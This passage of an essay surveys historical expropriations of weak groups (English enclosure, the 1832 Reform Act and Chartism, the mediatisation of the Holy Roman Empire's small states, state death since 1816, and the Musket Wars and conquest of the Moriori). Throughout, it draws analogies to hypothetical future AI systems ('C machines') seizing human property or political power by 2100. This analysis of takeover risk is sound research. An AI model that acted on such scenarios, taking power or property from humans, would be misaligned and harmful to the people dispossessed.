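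In 1750, people in over a third of English parishes did not hold land as private property in the modern sense, according to the Hoover Institution. A farmer owned strips scattered over several large open fields. Villagers could graze their animals on these fields after the harvest. On the common, they could pasture a cow, cut turf and furze for fuel, and dig clay or stone. Enclosure ended these rights, gathered each owner's strips into a compact farm, and put a hedge or fence around it.

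Enclosing a whole parish originally required every landowner's consent. Parishes with one or two owners managed this fairly easily, while those with many small owners often stayed unenclosed for generations. This is some support for the view that a smooth range of capabilities protects the weakest, since having many middling and small owners made enclosure harder. Around 1700, according to NBER's *Enclosure of Rural England Boosted Productivity and Inequality*, Parliament began to let the owners of three-quarters of the land, by value, petition for an act that would bind everyone else.

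Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer (2024) describe the procedure for parliamentary enclosure in *The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures*. The petitioners hired a lawyer to draft a bill, held a public meeting, and posted the petition on the church door for three summer Sundays. They sent Parliament a list of the parish's landowners, with the value of each holding and whether its owner was for, against or neutral. A committee, usually of local members of Parliament, checked the bill against a long set of rules before the House voted. If the bill passed, about three commissioners heard claims, divided the land and published a map. In Kingston Deverill, this last stage lasted from June 1782 to August 1785.

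Consent was weighted by the value of the land each person owned, so in a parish with forty landowners, two who owned 76 percent of the land by value could enclose it against the wishes of the other 38. Parliament set no exact threshold until 1836, when it settled on two-thirds, and it sometimes accepted less than three-quarters. People who used the common but owned no land were not on the list.

Commoners could claim compensation from the enclosure commissioners for the rights they lost. But many of these rights were customary, and a family that had always cut turf on the common might have no document to prove its right. Where a right to graze a cow belonged to a cottage, the compensation generally went to the cottage's owner, even if the cow belonged to the tenant.

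Owning land did not make smallholders safe either. Enclosure required surveyors, lawyers, roads and fences, which cost at least 12 pounds an acre on average, and owners paid in proportion to their holdings. A farmer with 20 acres might owe 240 pounds, almost five times his annual income in the late eighteenth century. If he couldn't borrow the money and enclosed land sold for 30 pounds an acre, he would have to sell eight acres to pay his share. At Barton-upon-Humber in Lincolnshire, three families who had pushed for enclosure ended up with 63 percent of the parish.

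### Higher yields and the argument about robbery

The effect of enclosure is hard to measure because parishes chose whether to apply to Parliament for an act. Parishes that had already enclosed most of their land bit by bit had little to gain from one, so comparing them with parishes that applied can make enclosure look useless. Heldring and colleagues got around this by using differences between the committees of local members that considered the bills. Some committees passed more of their bills than others, so a parish's chances depended partly on where it was. They compared parishes whose neighbours' petitions had done well with parishes whose neighbours' petitions had done badly, and estimate that an act raised wheat yields by 45 percent.

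The estimate applies to parishes for which the route through Parliament was a real option. Heldring and colleagues put the effect for an average parish 75 to 78 percent lower, which would be a gain of 10 or 11 percent. Among earlier historians, Robert Allen found that yields rose by 1.9 percent, while Michael Turner's figures suggest a rise of about a quarter. Heldring and colleagues also find better roads, more agricultural patents and more planting of turnips, which restored the soil but were hard to introduce on fields that villagers managed together.

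An enclosure act sharply increased inequality in land values. It raised the Gini coefficient by 0.22, and the average across the parishes studied was 0.74. The coefficient is 0 when all plots are worth the same and approaches 1 when one plot accounts for nearly all the value. More people also moved away from enclosed parishes. A research brief from the Cato Institute (2023) cites earlier work on Northamptonshire, which found that the number of small landowners fell by 21 percent in parishes after enclosure and did not change in parishes that remained open.

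Karl Marx called the enclosure acts a parliamentary form of robbery. The historian E. P. Thompson thought them "a plain enough case of class robbery", though one that followed property rules made by property owners. But W. E. Tate, who studied the records closely, found that the commissioners took great care over legal claims, and Heldring and colleagues report that most scholars now see little corruption in the process and reject the word "robbery". The historian J. D. Chambers doubted Marx's claim that enclosure had driven the poor off the land and into the factories. Heldring and colleagues find that migrants from enclosed parishes were more likely to go to industrial areas, mainly because their parishes were closer to those areas, but were no more likely to work in manufacturing.

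The two sides are partly answering different questions, because honest commissioners could give every legal owner his due and still leave a family without grazing or fuel. Arthur Young, a writer on farming who had long campaigned for enclosure, came to think that the poor lost out under nearly all the acts. He wrote in 1801 that a villager could truthfully say, "I had a cow, and an Act of Parliament has taken it from me." Taking away a valuable customary use without paying the user was expropriation, even if nobody broke a rule. Villagers' total losses are uncertain because nobody recorded most of what they took from the commons.

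Enclosure fits poorly with the idea that taking from one group makes everyone else afraid for their property. Parliament extinguished common rights for generations, and landowners invested more. They had no reason to fear being next, because the acts clearly separated people with legal title from people whose claims rested only on custom. The law drew this line through a population with almost no gaps in rank, and the acts made the titles of those above it more secure.

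Human owners in 2100 would be on the safe side of that line, since they would hold formal title. But the landowners' titles were safe partly because landowners sat in Parliament. Human owners would be more like the smallholders, who had title but little power. The enclosure acts did not take the smallholders' land away, but charged them for improvements they had not asked for and could not vote down. If the C machines wanted to rebuild all the world's farms and charged each owner a proportional share of the cost, humans could lose much of their land in the same way, even if every court upheld their deeds.

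### 1832 and the safe half of the nation

The landowners found people in the towns harder to control. Fewer than one adult in ten could vote before 1832, and large industrial towns such as Manchester and Birmingham had no members of Parliament of their own. From 1830, manufacturers, shopkeepers and workers campaigned together for reform, most famously in the Birmingham Political Union. Riots broke out in several cities when the House of Lords rejected a reform bill in 1831. In May 1832, when the Duke of Wellington seemed likely to form a government to stop reform, campaigners urged savers to withdraw their gold from the Bank of England.

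The bill's supporters were open about their aims. The historian Thomas Macaulay, then a young MP, argued in March 1831 that reform would protect the country from revolution. He said "we must admit those whom it may be safe to admit" in order to exclude those it was necessary to exclude. The Act of 1832 gave the vote in towns to men who occupied property worth at least £10 a year. The electorate of England and Wales grew from roughly 370,000 to 650,000, which was still fewer than one man in five, and most working men still could not vote.

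One version of Acemoglu and Robinson's model fits this well. In it, a revolution needs both the middle class and the poor, perhaps because the middle class supplies the organisers. Suppose that, in the population where the poor earn 40 and the middle class 80, a revolution would destroy 31 percent of all income and the two groups would share the rest, at 81 each. If the rich give only the middle class the vote, it sets a tax of 20 percent and each of its members has 82, so they no longer have a reason to revolt. The poor have 50 and would much prefer the 81, but they can't win alone.

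On this account, the middle class is useful to the weak as long as it is excluded from power, and sides with the rich once it is given a share. This can happen even if it doesn't dislike the poor. The rich only have to offer a concession it will accept, and because it is already fairly well off, a small one is enough.

The poor gain something in the model, because the new voters tax the rich and everyone gets an equal share. Britain's reformed Parliament did less for the poor. In 1834 it passed a new Poor Law, which aimed to stop giving relief to able-bodied people in their own homes. To get relief, they would have to enter a workhouse, where conditions were to be worse than those of the poorest independent labourer. Spending on relief fell from about £6.3 million a year to about £4 million within three years, helped by good harvests. A tax on occupiers of land and buildings paid for relief,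 so many of the new voters saved money when spending fell.

The new law was probably the work of an alliance of property owners that the Reform Act had widened, although it looks like a case of the middle class gaining power and then taking from those below. It might well have passed without the new voters. The government had appointed the commission that proposed the law in February 1832, before the Reform Act passed. Landowners still filled most of the seats in the Commons, and they paid for relief too.

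The same Parliament sometimes protected the weak. In 1833 it restricted child labour in textile mills and abolished slavery in most of the British Empire, after a long campaign in which middle-class people were prominent. Enslaved people could not have rewarded or threatened British shopkeepers, which suggests that conscience sometimes leads people to protect the weak when fear and self-interest do not. Still, Parliament paid 20 million pounds in compensation, all of it to the slave owners, who had held legal title.

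### Special constables

Working people who had campaigned for reform in 1832 felt cheated. From 1838, many of them supported the People's Charter, a programme of parliamentary reform that included votes for all men and a secret ballot. The Chartists did not ask for anybody's property, but Macaulay, who had wanted to give the middle class the vote, told the Commons in 1842 that votes for all men would be incompatible with civilisation, because civilisation rested on the security of property and the poor would use their votes to plunder the rich.

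The Chartists called a mass meeting on Kennington Common in London for 10 April 1848, a few weeks after a revolution in Paris drove out the king of France. The government brought in troops and swore in special constables, unpaid civilians with armbands and truncheons. Estimates of the number of constables range from about 85,000 to 170,000. They probably outnumbered the crowd on the common, though estimates of the crowd vary even more. The police let the meeting go ahead but would not let a procession cross the Thames, and the Chartists sent their petition to Parliament by cab.

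Shopkeepers, clerks and professional men turned out in large numbers. Sixteen years earlier, people like them had helped to threaten the government. They were not softliners that day, in Acemoglu and Robinson's terms, but the model allows for this. In the earlier example, the middle class would lose 8 percent of its income to a democracy of the poor, so it supports any repression that costs less, and a day's duty with a truncheon cost very little.

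Many of the constables were working men, some of whom joined under pressure from their employers or agreed only to guard their own workplaces. Since the government also recruited from below the middle class, having the vote cannot have been the only reason for taking its side.

The French monarchy, by comparison, gave the vote to only about 250,000 men in a population of 35 million, which left out most of the middle class. The king relied on the National Guard, a part-time force with many middle-class members, and in February 1848 much of the Guard refused to defend him. That June, after the new republic had given all men the vote, guardsmen from the richer districts helped the army crush a workers' uprising in Paris. The king had lost the middle class's support by excluding it from the vote, but that exclusion had not made it a lasting ally of the workers.

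### Votes for those below

Even so, workers did not remain excluded from the vote. The Second Reform Act of 1867 roughly doubled the electorate and brought in many urban working men. Parliament introduced the secret ballot in 1872, extended the vote to most rural householders in 1884, and in 1918 gave it to nearly all men and many women. If intermediate agents always joined the strong to keep the weak down, we would expect the voters of 1832 and their representatives to have blocked these reforms.

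One explanation for extending the vote is that the strong needed allies against each other. The Conservatives under Lord Derby and Benjamin Disraeli were competing with William Gladstone's Liberals, and Disraeli may have hoped that new voters would be grateful. Acemoglu and Robinson show how such competition could work in their model, but they doubt it explains what happened. They think the threat of unrest among people without the vote mattered more, as it had in 1832. In 1866, a crowd had torn down the railings of Hyde Park during a banned reform meeting.

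The two explanations have different implications for humans in 2100. If British workers won the vote because of competition, two evenly matched groups of machines might each offer humans a share in government in return for support, provided that human support was still useful. If workers won it because they could threaten unrest and employers needed them, the precedent wouldn't help idle humans, who would be neither dangerous nor needed.

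Macaulay's prediction of plunder also proved wrong for a long time. In 1875, eight years after the Second Reform Act, income tax was two pence in the pound, or less than 1 percent. The middle class did act as a buffer for the rich, and the new working-class voters were less eager to take rich people's property than he had feared.

The rich were less secure a century later, especially those who lived on income from property. From 1974 to 1979, Britain taxed the highest earnings at 83 percent and the highest investment incomes at 98 percent. The surcharge on investment income drew a line between people who worked and people who lived on property, similar to Filan's line between the useful and the useless, even though Britain was a peaceful democracy with a huge middle class. Owners kept their assets, but at the top rate they kept only 2 percent of the income from them. Later governments cut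 the top rates and abolished the surcharge.

### Who pays the people in the middle

The political scientists Ben Ansell and David Samuels argue in *Inequality and Democratization* (2014) that democracy usually comes from groups in the middle that are growing rich without having political power, and that fear those above them will use the state to take what they earn. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, by contrast, democracy is a way for the poor to take from the rich. Ansell and Samuels find that countries where incomes are becoming more unequal, often because industry is creating new fortunes, are more likely to become democratic, whereas countries where land ownership is unequal are less likely to.

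This is closer to what Assadi hopes for from the A and B machines, which would also be new owners under a stronger power. But the rules they win would protect the humans only if those rules covered everyone who owns property. The rules that the men of 1832 won covered occupiers of 10-pound houses.

In *The Autocratic Middle Class* (2020), Bryn Rosenfeld studied middle-class people who do not press for such rules. Using surveys from the former communist countries, she found that professionals who work for the state are less likely to support democracy than private-sector professionals with similar education and incomes. An autocrat pays the state employees' salaries and could stop doing so. A growing middle class can therefore strengthen an autocrat if most of its new members work for the state.

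By the same reasoning, a B machine that rents its chips from C and sells all its work to C is unlikely to defend the humans, even if it is nearly as capable as C. A B machine that owns its data centre and has thousands of customers is in a better position to object. Machines could fill every grade of ability between humans and C, and almost all of them could still work for C.

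## The small states of the Holy Roman Empire, 1648 to 1806

The weakest members of the Holy Roman Empire also depended on a powerful patron, which helped them survive for about 150 years. The Empire was a loose union of mostly German territories under an elected Emperor, who almost always came from the Habsburg family, the rulers of Austria. In the late eighteenth century it still had almost 300 member states. The smallest were abbeys, counties and free cities, some with only a few thousand people. Above them came prince-bishops, who governed territories as well as dioceses, then mid-sized states such as Baden, Württemberg and Bavaria, and finally Prussia and Austria, which were much larger than the rest. Several hundred imperial knights, some of whom ruled a single village, were too small to be counted as member states.

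The Peace of Westphalia, which ended the Thirty Years' War in 1648, confirmed that even the knights answered only to the Emperor. The Empire's members therefore ranged widely in size under a shared law, and many could not have held off one regiment. Yet between Westphalia and the wars with revolutionary France, no German prince abolished a church state.

### Courts, clients and rivals

Small states could sue large ones in the Empire's two supreme courts, the Imperial Chamber Court and the Aulic Council. Neither court had troops, so both relied on princes to enforce their judgments. When Duke Karl Eugen of Württemberg taxed his subjects without the consent of their assembly, the assembly sued him before the Aulic Council in 1764, and he had to settle in 1770. Backing from Prussia, Denmark and Hanover helped the assembly.

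The Emperor had his own reasons to protect the small states. Bishops and abbots usually supported him, and many of them had votes in the Imperial Diet, the Empire's assembly. After most church states disappeared in 1803, the Emperor objected to a new plan for the Diet's College of Princes that gave Protestants 77 votes and Catholics 53.

Rivalry among the large states also helped protect the small ones. If Prussia had annexed a bishopric, Austria would have been relatively weaker, so each had a reason to stop the other from expanding. In 1785, when Emperor Joseph II tried to obtain Bavaria in exchange for the Austrian Netherlands, Frederick the Great of Prussia organised a League of Princes against him, and the Archbishop of Mainz joined it. As in the model of coalitions that expel members, a weak agent had some value while stronger ones were closely matched.

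These protections nearly failed in the 1740s. Charles VII of Bavaria, the first Emperor in three centuries from outside the Habsburg family, had too little land to support his position. In 1743 a Prussian minister proposed giving him three bishoprics and three free cities. Frederick added Salzburg to the list and Charles added two more bishoprics, although he had sworn at his coronation to protect them all. The bishops discussed raising an army of 40,000 men, but Charles died in 1745, before it became clear whether they could.

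### Donauwörth

The courts could also hand a small state to its neighbour. Donauwörth was a mostly Protestant free city on the Danube, next to Catholic Bavaria. In 1606 a Protestant crowd there broke up a Catholic procession. The Aulic Council outlawed the city, and Emperor Rudolf II asked Duke Maximilian of Bavaria to enforce the sentence, although by custom the job belonged to the Protestant Duke of Württemberg. Maximilian's troops occupied the city in December 1607. He then charged the city for the expedition and, because it couldn't pay, kept it as security. English smallholders later lost land in a similar way, to pay for enclosures they had not asked for.

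Other Protestant states feared that they would be next, and in 1608 several of them formed a defensive alliance, the Protestant Union. The alliance did not win back Donauwörth, which regained its freedom only in 1705, when a later Emperor was at war with Bavaria. Bavaria recovered the city in the peace settlement nine years later.

### Princes paid with other people's land

By the end of 1794, French armies had conquered most of the Empire's land west of the Rhine. To get the German princes who had ruled there to accept the loss, France offered them land east of the river that belonged to weaker members of the Empire. In August 1796 it secretly promised Prussia the bishopric of Münster. It also signed treaties that month promising to help Baden and Württemberg get church land.

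In the Treaty of Lunéville (1801), the Emperor gave up the left bank of the Rhine and agreed that the Empire would compensate the "hereditary Princes" who had lost land there. Bishops had also lost land there, but they were elected by the canons of their cathedrals, so the treaty promised them nothing, and their remaining territory became available to compensate others.

Defenders of the church states pointed out that earlier treaties had left each ruler to bear his own losses. If there had to be compensation, they argued, every member of the Empire should contribute and nobody should receive more than he had lost. They warned that abolishing all the church states would destroy the Empire. Their opponents replied that France insisted on it and the Empire needed peace, so it was right to sacrifice a part to save the whole.

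France and Russia drew up the plan. German envoys went to Paris with lists of the territories their princes wanted, and many offered bribes. A committee of eight members of the Empire turned the plan into a formal settlement in February 1803. By then, Prussian, Bavarian and other troops had already occupied much of what their rulers were due to receive. The settlement spared only three church rulers: the Elector of Mainz, who moved to Regensburg, and the heads of two religious orders of knights. The Elector and one of the two orders had seats on the committee.

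In all, 112 members of the Empire disappeared. The church lands that changed hands had 2.36 million inhabitants, and the number of free cities fell from 51 to 6. Small princes and counts generally received no more than they had lost, and some got only an annuity. The larger states did much better:

| State | Land lost (km²) | Land gained (km²) | People lost | People gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
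| Prussia | 2,000 | 12,000 | 140,000 | 600,000 |
| Bavaria | 10,000 | 14,000 | 600,000 | 850,000 |
| Baden | 450 | 2,000 | 30,000 | 240,000 |
| Württemberg | 400 | 1,500 | 30,000 | 120,000 |

Baden gained eight inhabitants for each one it lost. Together the four states lost 800,000 inhabitants and gained 1.81 million, so less than half of their gains compensated for losses. Hanover received the bishopric of Osnabrück although it had lost nothing.

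A line between dynasties and everyone else fits the settlement better than one between secular and church rule. Church states were an obvious target, because Protestant princes had taken over church territories during the Reformation, the Peace of Westphalia had confirmed about twenty of these seizures, and by the 1790s many people thought that states run by bishops were out of date. But the 45 free cities that vanished were secular, and like the bishoprics they had no ruling family. The line between dynasties and everyone else also left every prince who took part on the safe side, as Grace's argument would lead us to expect.

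A late addition to the settlement also let the princes confiscate monasteries inside their own territories, though these monasteries had never been independent states. The richer Bavarian monasteries controlled about 28 percent of all Bavaria's peasant holdings. Bavaria and other states sold so much monastic property at once that they flooded the market and made less profit than they had expected.

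### The small princes' turn

The smaller dynasties did not stay safe for long. Within a year of the settlement, Bavaria, Württemberg, Hesse-Cassel and others began to seize the estates of the imperial knights, which the settlement had left alone. The Prince of Leiningen joined in, although he had only just received his own principality as compensation for land he had lost to France. In January 1804 the Emperor declared the seizures illegal. He prevented further seizures by threatening force, but he could not make the princes return what they had taken. After Napoleon defeated Austria at Austerlitz in December 1805, the Emperor could no longer make such threats.

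In July 1806, Napoleon's German allies formed the Confederation of the Rhine under his protection. Its founding treaty let them absorb their smaller neighbours, and more than 100 small secular states lost their independence. Emperor Francis II dissolved the Empire on 6 August, much as the defenders of the bishops had predicted. By the end of the year, only three free cities remained, and Baden had taken over the Prince of Leiningen's three-year-old principality.

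Other small rulers made the same mistake. During the bargaining over church lands, the dukes of Arenberg, Croÿ and Looz, the Prince of Salm-Kyrburg and the counts of Sickingen and Wartenberg all lobbied French diplomats for a share. By the end of 1810, all six had lost their territories. Arenberg absorbed Croÿ's state in 1806, and France later annexed Arenberg. These rulers had every reason to fear being next, but they lobbied anyway. Turning down an abbey would not have saved the others, and it would have left a count with less to live on.

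The smallest states were not always taken first. The Prince of Fürstenberg lost a state with roughly 100,000 people, while Liechtenstein, with a few thousand, kept its independence. Liechtenstein's prince was an Austrian general who had negotiated with Napoleon and apparently impressed him. The two small Hohenzollern principalities in the south survived partly because one of their princesses was a friend of Napoleon's wife, Josephine, and one of the principalities received a piece of Fürstenberg. Hanson expects well-connected victims to save themselves by getting the robbers to pick someone else, and something like this seems to have happened here.

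### Why the middling states went along

Baden, Württemberg and Bavaria would have been the natural leaders of a resistance, but they lay between France and Austria and had reason to fear both. Austria had tried to acquire Bavaria twice since 1777, but France wanted all three strong enough to help against Austria and could reward their loyalty with land that belonged to others. Russia was also friendly to them, since Tsar Alexander's mother came from Württemberg and his wife from Baden.

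Each prince also had to decide without knowing whether the others would stand by him. Baden had already lost 30,000 people to France, whatever it did next. If it refused the 240,000 it was offered, a neighbour would probably take them and become more dangerous. Even Austria, which had opposed abolishing the church states because it needed their votes, fought hard for its share once it saw that it could not save them. In Cason and Mui's experiments, subjects often stayed quiet for a bribe worth a sixth of what the victim lost, whereas France offered the German princes nearly everything it helped them take.

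The German settlements are also a good example of agents in the middle passing their losses down. The princes lost land to France by 1794 and took land from the bishops in 1802. They took more than twice as much as they had lost, so they were not just making up for a loss.

In return for French protection, the treaty of 1806 required Bavaria to supply 30,000 soldiers, Württemberg 12,000 and Baden 8,000. Most of the Bavarians who marched to Russia with Napoleon in 1812 never came home. All three states changed sides in 1813, early enough to keep most of their gains, and their ruling families stayed on their thrones until 1918.

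The range of sizes among the Empire's states was much the same in 1802 as in 1790, but France had become stronger than the powers that used to protect the small states. So a smooth range of strength was not enough to protect the weakest once their protectors failed.

### Pensions and private estates

Few of the dispossessed rulers ended up poor. A former prince-bishop lost his palace but remained a bishop, kept his title and rank, received between 20,000 and 60,000 gulden a year for life, and had the use of a summer residence. The princes could easily afford this. Thirty pensions at the top rate would have cost 1.8 million gulden a year, while the church lands brought in 12.7 million. The pensions also ended when the bishops died, and there were no heirs to pay. Humbler people often did worse. Some states turned monks out without a pension and crowded nuns into convents that were meant to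 close once the nuns had died.

The secular rulers who lost their states in 1806 generally kept their private estates, along with minor courts and some feudal rights. In 1815 the Congress of Vienna, which redrew the map of Europe after Napoleon's defeat, refused to restore their states. But it ruled that the more important of these families were still equal in birth to reigning monarchs, so they could marry into royal houses. The precedent of 1803 had spread, but in a milder form. It may have been milder because the princes who took over these states also lived on inherited land and did not want to cast doubt on anyone's title to it.

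In 2100, machines could follow the example of 1806 and take political power from human owners but let them keep their farms. They could also follow the example of 1803, giving each owner a comfortable pension but leaving her no farm to pass on to her children.

### State deaths since 1816

By 1815, only 39 German states remained. Some had grown by absorbing others, but this did not protect them permanently. In 1866 Prussia annexed Hanover, Hesse-Cassel, Nassau and the free city of Frankfurt.

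*State Death in the International System*, by the political scientist Tanisha Fazal (2004), examines why some states disappear and others survive. Fazal counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. According to Knowt's study notes on the article, 50 of the 202 states that have existed since 1816 died, 35 of them violently, which is 17 percent of all the states. Fazal's *The Return of Conquest?* (2022) puts the share of states that died violently at about a quarter for the years up to 1945, when a state disappeared every three years on average. The higher figure probably reflects a longer list of states. *State Membership in the International System* describes how Fazal added a number of states after searching British and French archives for their treaties.

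Fazal found that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were significantly more likely to die than other states. Their risk of violent death was about 2.4 times as high, according to the study notes. Both rivals may prefer to leave the buffer alone, but each is tempted to strike first because it can't trust the other to hold back.

A buffer state lies between other powers and can have any level of strength. Poland had more than ten million people when Austria, Prussia and Russia began to divide it in 1772, and by 1795 they had taken all of it. During those years, Austria and Prussia left the German bishoprics alone, although many also lay between the two powers and were far weaker than Poland. Russia's involvement explains part of the difference. But Poland was also outside the Empire, so the Empire's courts had no jurisdiction there, and the Emperor had no Polish clients whose votes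 he might lose. This comparison is probably the best evidence that belonging to the Empire protected its small members.

Fazal also found that a state's power had little to do with its survival. This may not hold for the weakest agents, because the data leave out the very weakest states. A nineteenth-century state normally needed at least 500,000 people to be included, and all 51 free cities together had only 815,000. In Germany, most of the very weakest states had already disappeared by 1816.

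In *How States Die*, Lemke (2025) studied smaller powers he calls territorial contenders, groups in the developing world that control territory without being sovereign states. His chapter *Political Geography and the Survival of States* (2025) strongly supports the finding about buffers and adds that buffers are more likely to lose wars.

Trade gave weak states less protection than diplomatic recognition did. Fazal reports that Latin American and Middle Eastern countries, where powers such as Britain and France kept embassies and consulates, survived more often than African and Asian countries that had only signed commercial treaties with them. Britain signed treaties with Indian states from Sindh to Punjab but never set up diplomatic missions there, and later conquered them. These states were trading partners, which counts against Hanson's hope that trade will tie machines to humans.

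The colonial powers respected each other's property. Goettlich (2025), in *Territorial Integrity As an Etiquette of Thieves*, finds that between 1815 and 1914 no European state conquered land from another's established colonies. Europeans regarded themselves as civilised and used this to justify one law among themselves and another for the people they colonised. Portugal and Belgium were much weaker than Britain, but both kept large African colonies. Their standing as European states protected them better than their armies could have. This pattern supports Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect machines to respect each other's property but not humans'.

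### The norm against conquest

Violent state deaths almost stopped after 1945. Fazal's main explanation is a norm against conquest, which the UN Charter put into law. Some states followed it because they had no territorial ambitions, some because they wanted to avoid another world war, and others because they feared punishment. The United States had already finished its conquests and had the power to enforce the norm, as it did when it led the coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991. Fazal adds that nuclear weapons made great powers more cautious and that trade gave countries access to resources without conquest.

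The newly independent states of Africa come closest to what Assadi hopes for from machines. Colonial governments had drawn borders that split many peoples between countries, so almost any country could have claimed land from a neighbour or lost some to one, and the likely aggressors were not a separate group from the likely victims. "We agreed that we would settle for the borders that we inherited," Kenya's ambassador to the UN told the Security Council in February 2022. Most African borders have lasted, although governments were often too weak to defend them.

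Lemke questions whether the norm explains the decline. In *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025), another chapter of his book, he looks only at the developing world and finds a fall in deaths after 1945 among territorial contenders but not among sovereign states. This is odd, because the norm is supposed to protect sovereign states.

*Evolution of Territorial Conquest after 1945* argues that states have become more reluctant to risk war but no less willing to take land. Before 1945, they often started a war and then tried to occupy large territories. Now they more often seize a small area, preferably one with few people and no garrison, and hope the victim won't fight for it. The political scientist Dan Altman has collected 175 cases of attempted conquest between 1918 and 2024, according to New Books Network's *Dan Altman, "Taking Territory"*. If machines behaved this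 way, C might never try to abolish human property, but it could still take it piece by piece, choosing the pieces nobody would defend.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was the first attempt to conquer an entire recognised country since Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. In E-IR's *Interview*, after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, Fazal described Ukraine as in some ways a buffer between Russia and NATO. She guessed that the West would have reacted much more strongly if Russia had tried to take the whole country. The West did react more strongly in 2022, with far heavier sanctions and large deliveries of weapons.

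Three years later, RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) described the norm as crumbling, and President Trump was talking about annexing Canada and Greenland. But Russia had failed to absorb all of Ukraine, and about 80 percent of pairs of neighbouring countries had never had a territorial dispute or had settled their last one at least twenty years earlier. In May 2026, the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026) still reported that large conquests had declined since 1945 while small ones had persisted. Fazal's finding about the death of whole states has therefore held so far. She warned in 2022 that a limited conquest that other countries accepted might damage the norm more in the long run than a larger one they rejected.

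## New Zealand's Musket Wars and the conquest of the Moriori

Māori in the early nineteenth century had no norm against conquest. They lived in independent tribes (iwi) without a common ruler or court, and by custom a tribe could gain land by seizing and occupying it. But their wars were usually small. War parties set out in autumn, after people had stored food for the winter, and fought hand to hand with clubs. Then European ships brought muskets, which some tribes obtained years before others.

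The first muskets were unreliable and slow to reload. In 1807 or 1808, Ngāti Whātua warriors with traditional weapons ambushed and defeated a Ngāpuhi force that had muskets. The Ngāpuhi chief Hongi Hika survived by hiding in a swamp, but his uncle and two brothers died. By 1815 he was convinced that muskets would work if he had enough of them, according to *Hongi Hika* on NZHistory, the New Zealand government's history website.

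Hongi controlled much of the trade with Europeans in the Bay of Islands, in the far north. He protected a mission there from 1814 and guaranteed the safety of visiting ships. The missionaries refused to sell guns but supplied iron tools, which helped his people grow potatoes and flax to trade to ships' crews for guns. Chiefs of other tribes complained about his hold over the missionaries.

He also needed workers. In 1818 he led a war party that destroyed 50 villages and took about 2,000 captives, whom he set to work preparing flax. Two years later he travelled to England to help with a Māori dictionary and met King George IV, who gave him a suit of armour and other presents. On the way home he traded most of the presents in Sydney for 300 muskets, but he kept the armour, which later saved his life. In 1821 he attacked tribes around Auckland and Coromandel and took another 2,000 captives,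 and over the next few years his armies fought as far south as Rotorua.

Muskets helped their owners take captives, whose work paid for more muskets. If ten captives could prepare enough flax in a year to buy one musket, 2,000 captives would earn Hongi 200 muskets a year, two-thirds of the number he had brought from Sydney. So a small early lead could grow quickly, as in Jandoc's version of the coalition model, where winners gain power from what they win.

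### The race to catch up

According to NZHistory, tribes under threat had no choice but to buy guns and launch campaigns of their own. Assadi and Grace expect the fear of being next to make agents spare the weak. In New Zealand, a tribe that feared its northern neighbour could make itself safer by raiding its southern one, since captives and land helped it pay for guns. If the same were true in the earlier example of an A machine that owns 100, joining the robbery would reduce the machine's chance of losing everything, so foresight would give it no reason to refuse.

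In 1822 Ngāpuhi defeated the Waikato tribes, who lived south of Auckland, at Mātakitaki. Waikato then acquired muskets and attacked the tribes of Taranaki, further down the west coast. Some Taranaki people moved south and joined Ngāti Toa, who had left their home at Kāwhia after years of fighting with their neighbours. Ngāti Toa's chief, Te Rauparaha, had chosen to settle on the Kāpiti coast partly because he could buy muskets there, according to *War, migration, and change*, by New Zealand's national museum, Te Papa. The allies then attacked Ngāi Tahu in the South Island.

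Tribes often had old grievances to avenge, so the spread of muskets is not the only explanation for this chain of attacks. The historian Angela Ballara argues that the wars followed Māori custom and would have happened without muskets, though with fewer deaths. A tribe that lost land to one neighbour and then attacked another may have been avenging an earlier insult from the second.

Nobody counted the dead, so the figures are estimates. NZHistory's *Musket Wars* estimates that 20,000 people were killed between 1818 and the early 1830s, but also refers to "tens of thousands". Another NZHistory page says only that thousands died, possibly more than the 18,000 New Zealanders killed in the First World War. The whole population was perhaps 100,000, so 20,000 deaths would be one person in five. A radio programme in the University of Auckland Library's catalogue puts the number killed, injured,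 enslaved or driven from their land at 50,000.

### Why the fighting died down

By around 1830 almost every tribe had muskets, and Te Papa describes uneasy truces between them. Tribes had also learned to protect their fortified villages with trenches and earthworks. Suppose a successful raid brings in 100 captives and a failed one loses 100 warriors. A chief who values the two equally gains by attacking only if he is more likely to win than lose. Hongi often had those odds in 1821, but few chiefs had them ten years later.

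Exhaustion also limited the fighting. Hongi took 3,000 warriors to Rotorua in 1823, but only 350 on his next campaign two years later. Ngāpuhi could not keep sending so many men away because they needed them to farm and fish. This drop came well before all tribes had muskets, so the balance of arms cannot be the whole explanation. European diseases also weakened the tribes, and Hongi died in 1828 of a wound from 1827.

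Ballara and the historian James Belich think potatoes contributed more to the bloodshed than muskets did, because they gave war parties enough spare food for long expeditions. Hongi also had captives grow potatoes to trade for guns. Potatoes help explain why the wars grew so large, but they are less helpful in explaining why the wars ended, since Māori went on growing them.

Christianity probably helped rivals make peace. NZHistory's *End of the wars* says that chiefs who had long ignored the missionaries listened to them more in the 1830s, when the chiefs wanted to stop fighting without losing face. But the missionaries had been in New Zealand since 1814, before the worst of the wars, so their presence alone was not enough to end the fighting.

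In 1835, about five years after the truces began, two displaced tribes sailed to the Chatham Islands and conquered a people who had no muskets and would not fight. This suggests that the truces came from the balance of arms more than from a general change of heart about war. Exhaustion could also explain them, since even a tired tribe could attack people who offered so little resistance. Near-equality in arms probably helped keep the peace among tribes with muskets, but it gave no protection to people without them.

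### The Moriori and Nunuku's law

The Chatham Islands, which the Moriori call Rēkohu, lie about 900 kilometres east of the South Island. The Moriori are descended from Polynesians who settled there between 1000 and 1400, probably coming from mainland New Zealand. In isolation they developed their own language and a society with few differences of rank. According to Te Ara, New Zealand's official encyclopedia, an ancestor called Nunuku banned killing after seeing bloody conflict between the islanders and later arrivals. His descendants kept this law for centuries.

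The Moriori and the Māori have the same Polynesian origins, the Moriori never occupied the mainland before the Māori, and many people of Moriori descent are alive today. Many New Zealanders, however, grew up with a false account. The 1916 and 1946 editions of the *School Journal*, a government magazine for schoolchildren, taught that the Moriori were an inferior race who had lived in New Zealand before the Māori and been driven out by them to the Chathams. Prominent ethnographers also declared the Moriori extinct. New Zealand's *Moriori Claims Settlement Act 2021* records the government's apology for spreading the myth.

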